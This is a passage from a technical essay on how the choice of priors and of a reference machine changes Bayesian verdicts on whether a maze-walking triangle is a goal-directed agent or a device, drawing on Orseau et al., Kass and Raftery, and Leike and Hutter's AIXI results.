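That comparison is lopsided, because the observer now expects firm habits from devices but still thinks an agent that errs half the time as likely as one that hardly ever errs. The matching change is a *Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior* on the error rate, which acts as if the observer had already seen half an optimal move and half a mistake. The 24 optimal moves then have the probability

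(0.5/1) × (1.5/2) × … × (23.5/24) = 0.1146,

which costs 2.17 nats where ln 25 cost 3.22. The agent score becomes 10.48 nats and the probability of an agent 53 per cent, nearly a tie. The same kind of change is worth 10.3 bits to the device and only 1.5 bits to the agent, because the device class learns its noise separately in each context and the agent class learns it once.

What counts as matching is also debatable. Researchers who infer Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables depend directly on which) score each variable with the same formula as the device mixture, and they have several standard priors for it. *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2017) lists three. Under the uniform prior, each outcome counts as seen once beforehand. Under the Jeffreys prior, each counts as seen half a time. The most common, BDeu, spreads a fixed number of imaginary observations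 evenly over all combinations of context and outcome. With 24 possible contexts and four moves, a single imaginary observation comes to 1/96 for each combination. The Dirichlet(1/4) prior corresponds to 24 imaginary observations, one per context.

| Imaginary count per move in each context | Device score (nats) | Prior on the agent's error rate | Agent score (nats) | Margin (bits) | Probability of an agent |
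|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 17.72 | uniform | 11.54 | +8.9 | 99.8% |
| 1/4 | 10.59 | uniform | 11.54 | −1.4 | 28% |
| 1/4 | 10.59 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 10.48 | +0.2 | 53% |
| 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 13.74 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 10.48 | +4.7 | 96% |
| 1/96 (BDeu) | 5.83 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 10.48 | −6.7 | 1% |

The last three rows all treat the two sides alike in some sense, but their results differ by more than 11 bits. The Jeffreys row gives every outcome on both sides half an imaginary observation. The row above it gives one observation to each context and one to the error rate, and the BDeu row gives one to each class as a whole.

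A better way to match the priors is to give both classes the same noise. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, recommends using one prior for a parameter that appears in both hypotheses, and Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, report conditions under which the choice of that prior has little effect on the comparison. Orseau and colleagues' description of devices as deterministic rules that occasionally make errors fits this approach, but their formula gives each context its own set of probabilities.

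Suppose instead that a device follows one of the 4^24 deterministic rules, all equally weighted, and slips at a single unknown rate, as an agent does. One rule in 4^4 = 256 prescribes the right move in all four contexts. The noise lowers the probability of both classes equally, so it cancels out whatever prior the observer puts on its rate. The device then needs 8 bits for its rule, while the agent needs 12 bits, of which 2 are for the choice of balloon and 10 for the ties. This 4-bit difference gives a 94 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. The device is favoured because the triangle always settles ties in the same way, which the rule predicts and the goal does not. This seems the fairest of the comparisons, since it treats both classes' mistakes alike. It also reverses the verdict that uniform priors gave with near certainty.

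### Why a larger sample does not remove the dependence

Statisticians call the ratio of the two mixtures' probabilities a *Bayes factor*, and the margin is its logarithm. As data accumulate, a prior's influence on the estimate of a quantity fades, but Kass and Raftery explain that its influence on a Bayes factor does not. Hu and McEwen (2026) draw the same contrast in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*.

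If the triangle repeats the constructed run a hundred times from the same starting point, it meets each context 600 times. The uniform prior then gives the habitual move a probability of 99.5 per cent and the Dirichlet(1/4) prior gives it 99.9 per cent, so their predictions hardly differ. But the gap between the two device scores grows from 10 bits to 65, because the scores include the early moves, which the uniform prior predicted badly, and because that prior learns more slowly. If the triangle instead varied its moves in fixed proportions, the gap would level off but not shrink to zero.

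The verdict can still become secure. In the repeated run there are 1,000 ties, each lowering the agent's score by one bit, so the device leads by about 900 bits even with uniform priors, and a gap of 65 bits no longer matters. *A Theoretical Analysis of the BDeu Scores in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2016) notes a similar result for networks, where the BDeu score finds a correct structure as the sample grows. But the sample needed can be very large. Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012), in *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, computed the best-scoring network for 20 data sets while varying the number of imaginary observations. In a data set with 32,561 records, settings of 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave networks with 28, 29, 31 and 33 links. In a smaller data set, a change from 1.00 to 1.02 added a link, because it moved the score for that link from −0.09 to +0.02.

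The best-known form of the problem is *Lindley's paradox*, published by Dennis Lindley in 1957. A conventional test of whether an average is exactly zero rejects zero at the 5 per cent level when the sample average is 1.96 standard errors away. Robert calculates that with 16,818 observations and a common choice of prior, the same result would leave a Bayesian who started with even odds 95 per cent sure that the average is zero. This happens because the alternative hypothesis spreads its prior probability over many possible values, and the data rule out nearly all of them.

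Robert does not think that this counts against Bayes factors in large samples. If the average really differs from zero, the number of standard errors keeps growing with the sample, and both methods eventually reject zero. The paradox arises only if that number stays fixed while the sample grows. Robert finds a second reading of the same formula more instructive. In it, the data stay fixed while the prior under the alternative gets wider, and the Bayes factor then favours zero without limit, whatever the data. This is *Bartlett's paradox*, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites it as a warning that priors can strongly affect the choice between models even in large samples.

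The list of 3,800 goals is a case of Bartlett's paradox with goals in place of numbers. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025), a paper on the search for planets around other stars, describes the same pattern. It reports that widening a prior into regions that the data exclude lowers a model's score roughly in proportion, without changing the estimates. Adding irrelevant goals to be open-minded about what the triangle might want therefore makes it harder for the triangle to count as an agent.

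Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that in the standard test of an average, every statistically significant result has a "flip point", a prior width above which the Bayes factor switches from supporting an effect to supporting no effect. For a result two standard errors from zero with 50 observations, the flip point is a prior standard deviation of 0.99. An analyst who chooses 0.8 finds evidence for an effect, and one who chooses 1.5 finds evidence against it, but the evidence is weak in both cases, at 0.3 and 0.6 bits. At three standard errors the flip point is 12.7, a width few people would choose by accident. How easily a verdict flips therefore depends on how far the flip point lies from the priors that people would defend. In the 24-step run the flip point is close, since the table's standard settings lie on both sides of it.

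### Reporting a range

The obvious remedy is to report the verdict for a family of priors. James Berger and other statisticians developed this approach, called *robust Bayesian analysis*. The analyst specifies a class of plausible priors and finds the highest and lowest results they give. Kass and Raftery suggest a simpler version, such as recomputing the result with a prior half as wide and with one twice as wide.

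Sometimes the verdict is the same across the range of priors tried. Kass and Raftery used data from 380 games to test whether the basketball player Vinnie Johnson had a "hot hand", meaning that his shooting ability varied from game to game by more than chance. They tried several sizes of variation. The evidence against a hot hand was about 6 to 1 for a variation of 3.5 percentage points, about 60 to 1 for 4.9 points, and far stronger for larger variations. Anyone who thinks a real hot hand means swings of five points or more would therefore conclude that Johnson didn't have one.

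Testing many priors on a complicated model used to take a lot of computing time, because each new prior meant fitting the model again. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, obtain the whole curve of Bayes factors from one additional fit that treats the width of the prior as an unknown. Hu and McEwen reuse samples from the original fit and report reducing computation by a factor of up to 6,000 on a problem in cosmology. Neither method is necessary in the maze, where the formulas are exact.

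One can also search for the point where the conclusion changes. *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research* (2025) steps through a grid of prior settings and reports the tipping point, the first setting that changes the conclusion about a treatment. For the 24-step run, the tipping point is an imaginary count of about 0.32 per move if the agent's error rate has a uniform prior, and about 0.24 if it has the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior. The triangle is judged an agent above that count and a device below it. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea to the evidence in historical case studies. In its running example, nine observations favour a hypothesis and three favour its rival, and reclassifying one of the nine takes the Bayes factor below the chosen threshold of 20.

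The range of results depends on the family of priors considered. An observer free to choose any prior could put all of the device class's weight on the one rule that fits the record, or on a rule that fits it terribly, and the range would then cover almost everything. Kass and Raftery note that the widest families give bounds too loose to be useful, which is why statisticians restrict them to priors of a reasonable shape, though what counts as reasonable is a judgement. The family also has to consist of *pairs* of priors, one for the agent and one for the device. Someone who varied only the device's prior in the 24-step run would report a swing from agent to device without noticing that the agent's prior had stayed the same.

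Another option is to average over the settings instead of reporting the result for each one. Silander and colleagues tried this with the number of imaginary observations, giving every value from 1 to 100 the same weight. This selected one network for each data set, but they point out that the prior over settings then also needs to be justified.

### Scoring only the later moves

Much of the sensitivity comes from the early moves, so one could let both classes learn from an initial segment and score them only on the rest. The result is a *partial Bayes factor*, an idea that Kass and Raftery trace to 1971.

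Suppose the first 12 steps of the constructed run are used for training, include three visits to each context and five of the ten ties, and leave no doubt about which balloon the triangle would be heading for if it were an agent. With uniform priors, the device's log loss on the last 12 steps is 5.74 nats and the agent's is 4.12, a margin of 2.3 bits for the agent. With the Dirichlet(1/4) and Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors, the losses are 2.01 and 3.81 nats, a margin of 2.6 bits for the device. The length of the goal list no longer matters, because the training steps have already identified the balloon. Switching between the two pairs of priors now shifts the margin by 4.9 bits instead of 8.8, but this still reverses the verdict.

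The verdict also depends on where the run is split into training and scored segments. If the triangle met two of the contexts only in the first half and the other two only in the second, training would not improve the device's predictions of the scored moves. The same Dirichlet(1/4) and Beta(1/2, 1/2) priors would then favour the agent by 2.1 bits, although the scores for the whole run would be unchanged. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) calls this dependence the main drawback of partial Bayes factors. Intrinsic Bayes factors reduce it by averaging over all the smallest usable training sets, and fractional Bayes factors avoid the split by training on a fraction of the likelihood of the whole record.

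A deeper difficulty is that scoring only the later moves tests how well each hypothesis predicts after it has been fitted to the earlier ones. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) recommends dropping the early terms when the aim is to find which trained model will predict best. For testing fixed hypotheses, it defends the full score and does not regard sensitivity to the prior as a defect. Its example is the orbit of Mercury, which general relativity predicted with almost no room for adjustment, while rival explanations such as an undiscovered planet could have fit many different orbits. A planet fitted to the early observations might have predicted the later ones quite well, so relativity's advantage would have been much smaller if only the later observations had been scored.

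The comparison of agents with devices depends on the same kind of credit. AlphaGo's policy network looks like an agent only because its rule is much longer than its goal. Given a long enough training segment, a device mixture that includes the rule would learn it, and its predictions of the remaining moves would be at least as good as those based on the goal. The rule's length would then not count against the device, so there would no longer be a reason to call the network an agent.

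## How far a change of reference machine can move the verdict

The priors considered so far covered a few goals and 24 contexts. Orseau and colleagues instead weight every computable rule and goal by its description length. The observer chooses only the reference machine, which determines all the weights. A different machine can shorten the descriptions of some goals and lengthen those of some rules, but only by a limited amount.

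### The invariance theorem

By the *invariance theorem*, an object's shortest descriptions in two universal languages differ in length by at most *c* bits, where *c* is the same for every object.

Grünwald and Vitányi prove this with LISP and Java as examples. Putting a Java interpreter written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for some string gives a LISP program that prints the same string. The shortest LISP program for that string is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the interpreter. A LISP interpreter written in Java gives a similar limit in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter. The length of such an interpreter is a *translation cost*.

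The proof requires machines that can run another machine's programs unchanged after a fixed prefix. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, points out that not every universal machine can do this. A universal machine could accept programs only in unary, as a row of 1s whose length encodes the program. A 20-bit program would then take more than a million 1s, and each further bit would double that number. No constant would cover the difference in length, so the theorem does not apply to such machines.

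Even where the invariance theorem applies, it is of little use for short strings. Grünwald and Vitányi call a single complexity figure "not very meaningful", because another language could change it by *c*. *LT2C2* (Romano, Sigman and Figueira, 2013), a study of the short sequences that people produce when they try to be random, notes that the constant is negligible for very long sequences but a "fundamental problem" for short ones like these. The maze records are also short. With four possible moves, a record of 25 moves takes only 50 bits to write out in full.

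### From description lengths to the margin

Suppose an observer switches from an old machine to a new one. Let *a* be the length of an interpreter that runs new programs on the old machine, and *b* the length of one that runs old programs on the new machine. Every new program, with the *a*-bit interpreter in front, is an old program for the same rule. The old device mixture therefore contains a copy of the whole new mixture, with every weight multiplied by 2^(−*a*), so

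old mixture ≥ 2^(−*a*) × new mixture.

By the same argument,

new mixture ≥ 2^(−*b*) × old mixture.

The switch can therefore raise the record's log-probability under the device mixture by at most *a* bits or lower it by at most *b* bits. The same limits hold for the agent mixture if the machine affects only the weights of the goals. The margin moves furthest when one mixture gains *a* bits and the other loses *b*, for a total of *a* + *b*, which is at most 2*c*.

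The thermostat's goal took 20 bits and its rule 24 in one language, and these lengths were reversed in another. Each length changed by only 4 bits, but the margin moved by 8, from 4 bits in favour of the goal to 4 against it, because the two lengths changed in opposite directions.

A verdict is therefore certain to survive the switch if its margin exceeds 2*c*, though one with a much smaller margin may survive too. Suppose the new machine requires 100 zeros in front of every program and otherwise works like the old one. The translation cost is 100 bits, but every rule and every goal becomes longer by the same amount, so both mixtures shrink equally and the margin stays the same. On another machine, a goal might grow from 40 to 210 bits and a competing rule from 60 to 225. If these two hypotheses dominate their mixtures, the margin falls by only 5 bits. The change in the margin depends on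 how differently the new machine treats goals and rules, which the translation cost does not measure.

### How long real interpreters are

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest interpreter for a given pair of languages, but any working interpreter gives an upper limit on it. Some of the smallest known interpreters come from the *lambda calculus*, a minimal formal language in which everything is a function. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) encoded its expressions as bit strings and wrote compact interpreters for them. According to the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs that Tromp entered, the interpreter for this language takes 232 bits when written in the language itself. Justine (2022) describes a variant that can implement itself in 170 bits.

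These figures indicate how long an interpreter for one very simple language is when written in another. They don't measure the translation between any two different languages, because each comes from an interpreter written in the same language it interprets. If *c* were 170 bits, only a margin above 340 bits would be certain to survive a change of machine. If *c* were 232 bits, the threshold would be 464.

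The largest margin in the maze is 49.3 bits, for the triangle that changes its target midway. Orseau and colleagues score it at 64.49 nats as a device and 30.30 as an agent that may switch goals, a difference equivalent to odds of about 700 trillion to one. Those scores did not depend on a reference machine, so the interpreter sizes do not show that they are unreliable. But if a comparison based on program lengths gave a margin of this size, the theorem would not guarantee that the verdict stayed the same after a switch between even two tiny languages.

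Larger languages can need longer interpreters to translate between them. Tromp's contest entry, an interpreter for the binary lambda calculus written in C, is 650 bytes, or 5,200 bits, without its decorative layout. That covers only one direction, and the other needs an interpreter for C written in the lambda calculus.

Short records could never meet such a threshold. Both universal classes contain a hypothesis that gives each of the four moves equal probability, which takes 2 bits per move. Neither class can therefore need much more than 2 bits per move, apart from the few bits needed to describe that hypothesis and, for the agents, a small penalty for the unknown error rate. Even if one class predicted every move perfectly, a margin of 340 bits would take about 170 moves, and most behaviour would take more because it favours one class less strongly.

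The guarantee becomes useful when the two languages are similar. Suppose the new language is the old one with one extra instruction, and the first bit of each program states whether the program uses it. Programs that don't use the instruction become one bit longer. Those that do can also run in the old language if they are preceded by a definition of the instruction, say 20 bits long. The new mixture is then at least half the old one and at most 2^20 times as large, so the margin can move by at most 21 bits. This change could not reverse a verdict with a margin as large as the wall-following triangle's (36.7 bits) or the circling triangle's (28.1 bits), but it might reverse the slow route's (16.6 bits). Two observers who disagree only about whether "go towards" deserves its own instruction can therefore settle many cases, although two who start from unrelated languages may be unable to.

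### A machine made to order

An observer who wants a particular verdict on a finite record can build a machine that delivers it. The tool is a lemma that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove in one line. Take any universal mixture ξ and any computable hypothesis ρ, and form

ξ′ = *q*ξ + *q*′ρ,

where *q* is positive, *q*′ is not negative and their sum is at most 1. The result is again a universal mixture, because every hypothesis keeps at least *q* times its old weight and ρ gets an extra *q*′. Leike and Hutter state the lemma for hypotheses about an agent's environment, but the same reasoning works for devices and goals.

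On the straight run to the magenta balloon, the triangle was an agent by 9.9 bits. Suppose the device mixture now gives weight 1/2 to ρ, the rule that produces exactly the recorded moves. The mixture then gives the record a probability of at least 1/2, so the device score falls from 26.2 bits to 1 bit. The agent score is still 16.3 bits, so the triangle is now a device by 15.3 bits.

The same trick turns devices into agents. For the circling triangle, the new goal gives a reward of 1 at every step where all moves so far match the record, so each recorded move is the only optimal one. With half the weight on this goal, the agent mixture gives the 25 moves a probability of at least 1/2 × 1/26, which is a score of at most 3.95 nats. The device score is 18.01 nats, so the verdict changes from device by 28.1 bits to agent by at least 20.3 bits.

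Sometimes a weight of 1/2 is not enough, because a very short rule already predicts the record well. The observer can then cut every old rule's weight to, say, 1/1,024 of its former value and give the rest to a rule that contradicts the record. This lowers the log-probability that the device mixture assigns to the record by 10 bits. A smaller fraction lowers it further, so the observer can push the margin in this direction without limit.

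Changing the prior in this way amounts to changing the machine. If a program begins with 0, the new machine runs the favoured hypothesis. If it begins with 1, the machine passes the remaining bits to the old machine. Every old program still works with a 1 added to the front, so the new machine is universal. The definition of a universal mixture in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) requires only that every hypothesis has a positive weight, that the weights add up to at most 1, and that a program can approximate them from below. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) reports that every such mixture is the prior of some universal machine, so any reweighting that meets these conditions also amounts to a change of machine.

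The idea is well known for single strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine that works like an ordinary one except that one very short program makes it run a long program that prints a chosen string. The paper calls such constructions artificial and states a preference for languages that are not "tailor-made to favor any particular string".

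The new machine is artificial because it has the record of the triangle's moves built in. Old programs need one extra bit to run on it. Running its programs on the old machine requires an interpreter and a description of the favoured hypothesis, which here means writing out the record. For a straight run of 19 moves, the record takes 38 bits, and the information in them came from watching the triangle. An observer who had to choose the machine before the run would have had to guess one sequence out of about 275 billion.

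That is a good reason to require observers to fix the machine in advance, which prevents the most blatant cheating, but a machine chosen in advance can still be biased. A language whose designer included an instruction for turning at walls favours devices in every maze with walls, and one with an instruction for finding shortest routes may favour agents. It is also not obvious which machine counts as the distorted one. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts "natural" universal machines, for which a string of zeros is simpler than a string that switches from zeros to ones, with "gruesome" ones. It argues that without a principled reason to prefer the natural kind, Solomonoff prediction gives no reason to expect another zero after a row of zeros.

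### When the machine also sets the agent's beliefs

The limit of 2*c* assumes that the machine affects the comparison in two places, the prior on devices and the prior on goals. In both, it changes the weight of a hypothesis but not the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the record. When the agent does not know its environment, the machine also affects the comparison in a third place. In the most general version of the definition, such an agent would be AIXI, whose beliefs start from a universal prior over all computable environments. The reference machine then determines what the agent believes, and therefore which actions are optimal for a given goal.

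A change of beliefs can change the probability of the record itself. Suppose every recorded move is the only optimal one for some goal under one set of beliefs, and a mistake under another. Each mistake is one of three possible wrong moves, so the record's probability under that goal falls by a factor of 3, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, per move. The total drop is about 40 bits over 25 moves and 1,585 bits over 1,000, although the length of the program that translates between the two machines stays the same. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

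They prove this with what they call the *dogmatic prior*. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always turn left", and imagine an environment ν that behaves exactly as the mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the reward is 0 forever after, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. By the mixing lemma, ξ′ is still universal.

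While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so its belief in ν stays at probability 1/(1 + ε). Values here are expected rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Departing from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If following π is worth more than ε, it is the only optimal choice. With ε = 0.01, the agent sticks to π unless the value of following it falls to about 0.01. The agent never finds out that hell does not exist, because it would have to depart from π to do so.

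Leike and Hutter extend this result to every policy when the agent has a finite lifetime of *m* steps (their Corollary 9). Only finitely many histories fit into *m* steps, and after each of them the policy has some positive expected reward under ξ. If ε is smaller than the smallest of these values, the policy is uniquely optimal throughout the agent's lifetime. Every policy is therefore the one AIXI would follow under some universal prior. McGregor and colleagues had to pair a behaviour with an environment that the system supposedly believes in, whereas here almost any behaviour can be optimal even though the agent does not rule out any computable environment.

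Suppose the circling triangle does not know the maze and believes that any move other than the next one in its circle means it will never reach a balloon. Whichever balloon it wants, each of its 25 moves is then the only optimal one, and the agent score is ln 26 = 3.26 nats against 18.01 for the device. The triangle is now an agent by 21.3 bits, although the priors on goals and devices are unchanged. But these beliefs explain the circle equally well whichever of the four balloons the triangle wants, so the observer learns nothing about its goal.

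Beliefs can also make an agent look like a device. Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes every policy optimal for an agent with a lifetime of *m* steps. If the possible actions are 0 and 1, the new machine treats the first *m* bits of a program as a mask. It flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1 and passes the result to the old machine. All masks have equal weight, so every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment, no matter what the agent chose. The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does.

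A version for four actions works the same way. If the triangle held such beliefs throughout the straight run of 19 moves, every balloon goal would give each move a probability of 1/4. The agent score would be 29.34 nats instead of 11.31, and a triangle that heads straight for the magenta balloon would count as a device by a margin of 16.1 bits.

These constructions cannot affect goals that depend only on the agent's own actions. In Leike and Hutter's setting, the reward comes from the environment, which can withhold it. In the 2018 definition, a reward function may also depend on the agent's actions. If the goal is "always turn left" for its own sake, turning left is optimal whatever the agent believes. When such a goal takes ℓ bits and fits all *T* moves of a record, the agent mixture gives the record a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ)/(*T* + 1) under any beliefs. This sets a lower bound on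 the agent score, but the goal only restates a rule, so it doesn't help an observer who wants a goal that explains more than the rule does.

### How far away the bad machines are

One could try to exclude these machines by requiring that the programs translating between them and some ordinary machine be short in both directions. Leike and Hutter give upper limits for the lengths of these programs. In the table, *K* is the length of the shortest description on the ordinary machine, and each entry in the middle column also has a constant added.

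| Prior of the bad machine | Extra bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime *m* | *K*(ordinary machine) + *K*(*m*) | *m* |
| Dogmatic, policy π, threshold ε | *K*(ordinary machine) + *K*(π) + *K*(ε) | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

With ε = 0.01, the ordinary machine's programs need only 7 extra bits on the dogmatic machine. In the other direction, the largest part of the extra length is often *K*(ordinary machine), the length of an interpreter that the ordinary machine needs for its own programs. For the binary lambda calculus, this length is Tromp's 232 bits. A policy such as "always turn left" and a round number such as 0.01 add little to it. A dogmatic machine with a simple dogma may therefore be about as close to an ordinary small language as another ordinary small language is. A limit on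 translation length would then exclude both or admit both, depending on how strict it is.

The number of bits in the right-hand column rises when the dogma is complicated or unattractive. A long, irregular policy has a large *K*(π). A policy with almost no prospect of reward needs a tiny ε, and each halving of ε adds a bit. For the circling triangle to keep circling in the hope of a balloon, ε might have to be very small. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds another bad machine to the table, with what it calls the Gödel prior. The ordinary machine's programs run on this machine with no extra bits, so a short translation in one direction does not rule out a bad machine.

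Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, and the one behind the indifference prior is obviously odd because it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. But they point out that limiting the length of the translation program only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

An observer can keep a system's assumed beliefs from depending on the reference machine by not deriving them from a universal prior. In the maze, Orseau and colleagues gave the agent the map, so its optimal moves did not depend on any machine. This works when the observer knows what the system knows. For an animal, or a program with an unknown history, the observer would have to assume its beliefs, and the verdict would depend on that assumption.

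### The same problem in a measure of intelligence

Before the 2018 paper, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence built from the same parts. A policy's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

Leike and Hutter show how much depends on that condition. For any version of the measure, an AIXI with a different reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The same can be done by keeping AIXI fixed and changing the measure. Let *x* be AIXI's first action, and consider an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is *x* and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. If the measure puts 99 per cent of its weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts differently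 scores at least 0.99. A similar construction can bring any computable policy, including one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

These results concern how well a policy performs, whereas the comparison of agents with devices concerns how well a goal explains a record. A system can clearly be an agent and still perform badly in most environments. But both depend on the machine because the mixing lemma lets one hypothesis take almost all the weight. This also explains why AIXI's predictions are more robust than its choices. When Solomonoff's mixture predicts a computable sequence, a change of machine alters the number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI likewise learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but a dogmatic prior can keep it from ever trying better ones. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, Leike and Hutter describe a dogmatic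 AIXI that gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than random guessing would. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the threat of hell has no effect and it predicts well again.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, lists dependence on the reference machine as one of two problems with Legg and Hutter's measure. The other is that simple environments determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments need more than 100 bits to describe. Alexander's alternative drops the weights and lets infinitely many environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent, each voting for the agent that earns more reward in it. The result still depends on which environments vote and which infinite groups of them count as a winning bloc, and different choices can reverse the ranking of the same two agents.

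## Why more data need not settle the question when both classes contain every program

A bad choice of reference machine matters most when the record is short, but even a long record need not remove its effect on the verdict about whether the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues write that Solomonoff's mixture learns so well that "the subjective prior bias quickly vanishes with evidence", which is true of predictions of the system's next output.

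### Predictions converge

The total log loss of a universal device mixture exceeds that of any ℓ-bit rule by at most ℓ bits. If the thermostat never departs from its 24-bit rule, the mixture's log loss on the whole record is at most 24 bits. Its loss grows by at least one bit whenever it gives the actual next output a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 24 times. In a language that needs 20 bits for the rule, it can happen at most 20 times. Observers using either language will therefore end up predicting the thermostat almost perfectly.

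*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar limit for any deterministic sequence. For random behaviour, Hutter's *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) reports that the expected squared errors of the mixture's predictions over an endless record sum to at most *K*(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant, where *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that if two observers agree on which events have probability zero, their predictions merge as data accumulate (cited in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, 2012).

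But "agent" is a label for the hypotheses that predict the system's outputs, not one of the outputs themselves, and Hutter warns that a Bayesian may never identify the true hypothesis if another one becomes indistinguishable from it in the long run. In an example from *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), the predictions converge on the true probabilities even though the posterior stays wrong about whether the pattern 010 can occur.

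### A maze where the label never settles

A small example shows how this happens with agents and devices. Each agent has one of the four balloon goals, each device follows one of the 4^24 deterministic rules, and both slip at the same unknown rate. One can rewrite any rule as the goal "make the move that this rule prescribes", and any balloon goal as a rule by giving the device the compass described earlier, which shows the moves that begin a shortest route. Neither rewriting changes the probability of any move.

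Now suppose the agent class puts three-quarters of its weight on the balloon goals and a quarter on the rewritten rules, while the device class puts three-quarters on the original rules and a quarter on the rewritten goals. Let *B* be the average probability that the balloon goals give the record and *R* the average that the rules give it. Then

margin = log₂ [(3*B* + *R*) / (*B* + 3*R*)].

If the triangle takes shortest routes to the magenta balloon that no rule for the 24 contexts can match, *B* keeps growing relative to *R*. The margin approaches log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the probability of an agent approaches 75 per cent. If the triangle follows walls instead, that probability approaches 25 per cent. Another million steps would not change either figure, although both mixtures would predict the triangle's moves about as well as anyone could. The prior weights determine how far the observed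 behaviour counts as an agent's. If they had been 99 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the limits would have been 99 per cent and 1 per cent.

Statisticians know this pattern from models that the data cannot fully identify. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives an example in which the Bayes factor between two such models tends to a positive, finite number, whereas with an identified model it would tend to zero or infinity. McGregor and colleagues observe that the 2018 method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents are already available. The original maze experiment had such classes, with four goals for the agents and simple reactions for the non-agents. Universal classes contain rewritten versions of each other's members, and the extra program length that rewriting requires limits how much the two mixtures can differ.

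### How far the agent can lead

The 2018 definition implies an upper and a lower limit on the margin. Orseau and colleagues note the upper limit: describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter to the description.

Let *a* be the length of a program that takes any goal, works out the optimal actions and gives each action the probability that the agent formula gives it. With this planner in front, the program for an ℓ-bit goal becomes a rule of ℓ + *a* bits that makes exactly the same predictions. As with an interpreter between two reference machines, it follows that

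device mixture ≥ 2^(−*a*) × agent mixture.

The margin cannot exceed *a* bits, and the probability of an agent cannot exceed 1/(1 + 2^(−*a*)). If *a* were 3 bits, the probability could not rise above 89 per cent. A realistic planner is much longer, since it must also contain the agent's knowledge of its environment, such as the map of the maze. If *a* is 300 bits, an observer can become practically certain that the system is an agent, but once the margin nears 300 bits, further data can add little to it.

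This limit undermines the argument for calling AlphaGo's policy network an agent, which relies on its list of weights being long. A universal device class also contains the rule "search every continuation to the end of the game and play a winning move, with occasional errors". The program for that rule is short, although running it would take longer than the age of the universe. The goal must be compared with this short program as well as with the list of weights, so its advantage cannot exceed the program's length. One proposed remedy is a prior that gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, such as the speed prior.

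The upper limit holds only if a program can do the planning. A program can do this in the maze, but the 2018 definition also allows arbitrary computable rewards and divides probability evenly among tied actions. No program can always tell whether two actions have exactly the same value. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that even in a known, computable environment, the guaranteed method for finding optimal actions only produces guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, with no sign of when they have settled. A program can compute an action within a fixed tolerance of the best and then stop. AIXI does not know its environment, and under its original definition no program can produce even guesses that eventually settle on the right answer.

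If the agent class consists of exact copies of AIXI with different goals, the device class need not contain any rule that matches them, and the agent class's lead could grow without limit. This could happen only with a system that no program can imitate. If a *k*-bit program can imitate a deterministic system, the device mixture always assigns that system's behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−*k*), so the agent class's lead never exceeds *k* bits.

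### How far the device can lead

The lower limit comes from the opposite rewriting, which turns a deterministic rule into a reward of 1 for following the rule and 0 otherwise. The agent's beliefs make no difference, as with the goal of always turning left for its own sake. The prescribed action is the only optimal one, because the agent cannot later make up the reward it loses by departing from the rule.

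Let *b* be the length of the extra code that turns a rule into this reward. A rule of ℓ bits becomes a goal of ℓ + *b* bits. If the system follows the rule for *T* steps, this goal gives the record a probability of 1/(*T* + 1). Adding up all the deterministic rules that fit the record gives

agent mixture ≥ 2^(−*b*) / (*T* + 1) × device mixture,

where the device mixture contains only deterministic rules. The margin therefore never falls below −*b* − log₂(*T* + 1). The extra code only has to run the rule, compare its output with the actual move and return 1 or 0, so *b* should be small in most languages. If it is 20 bits, the device can lead by at most 30 bits after 1,000 steps and 40 bits after a million.

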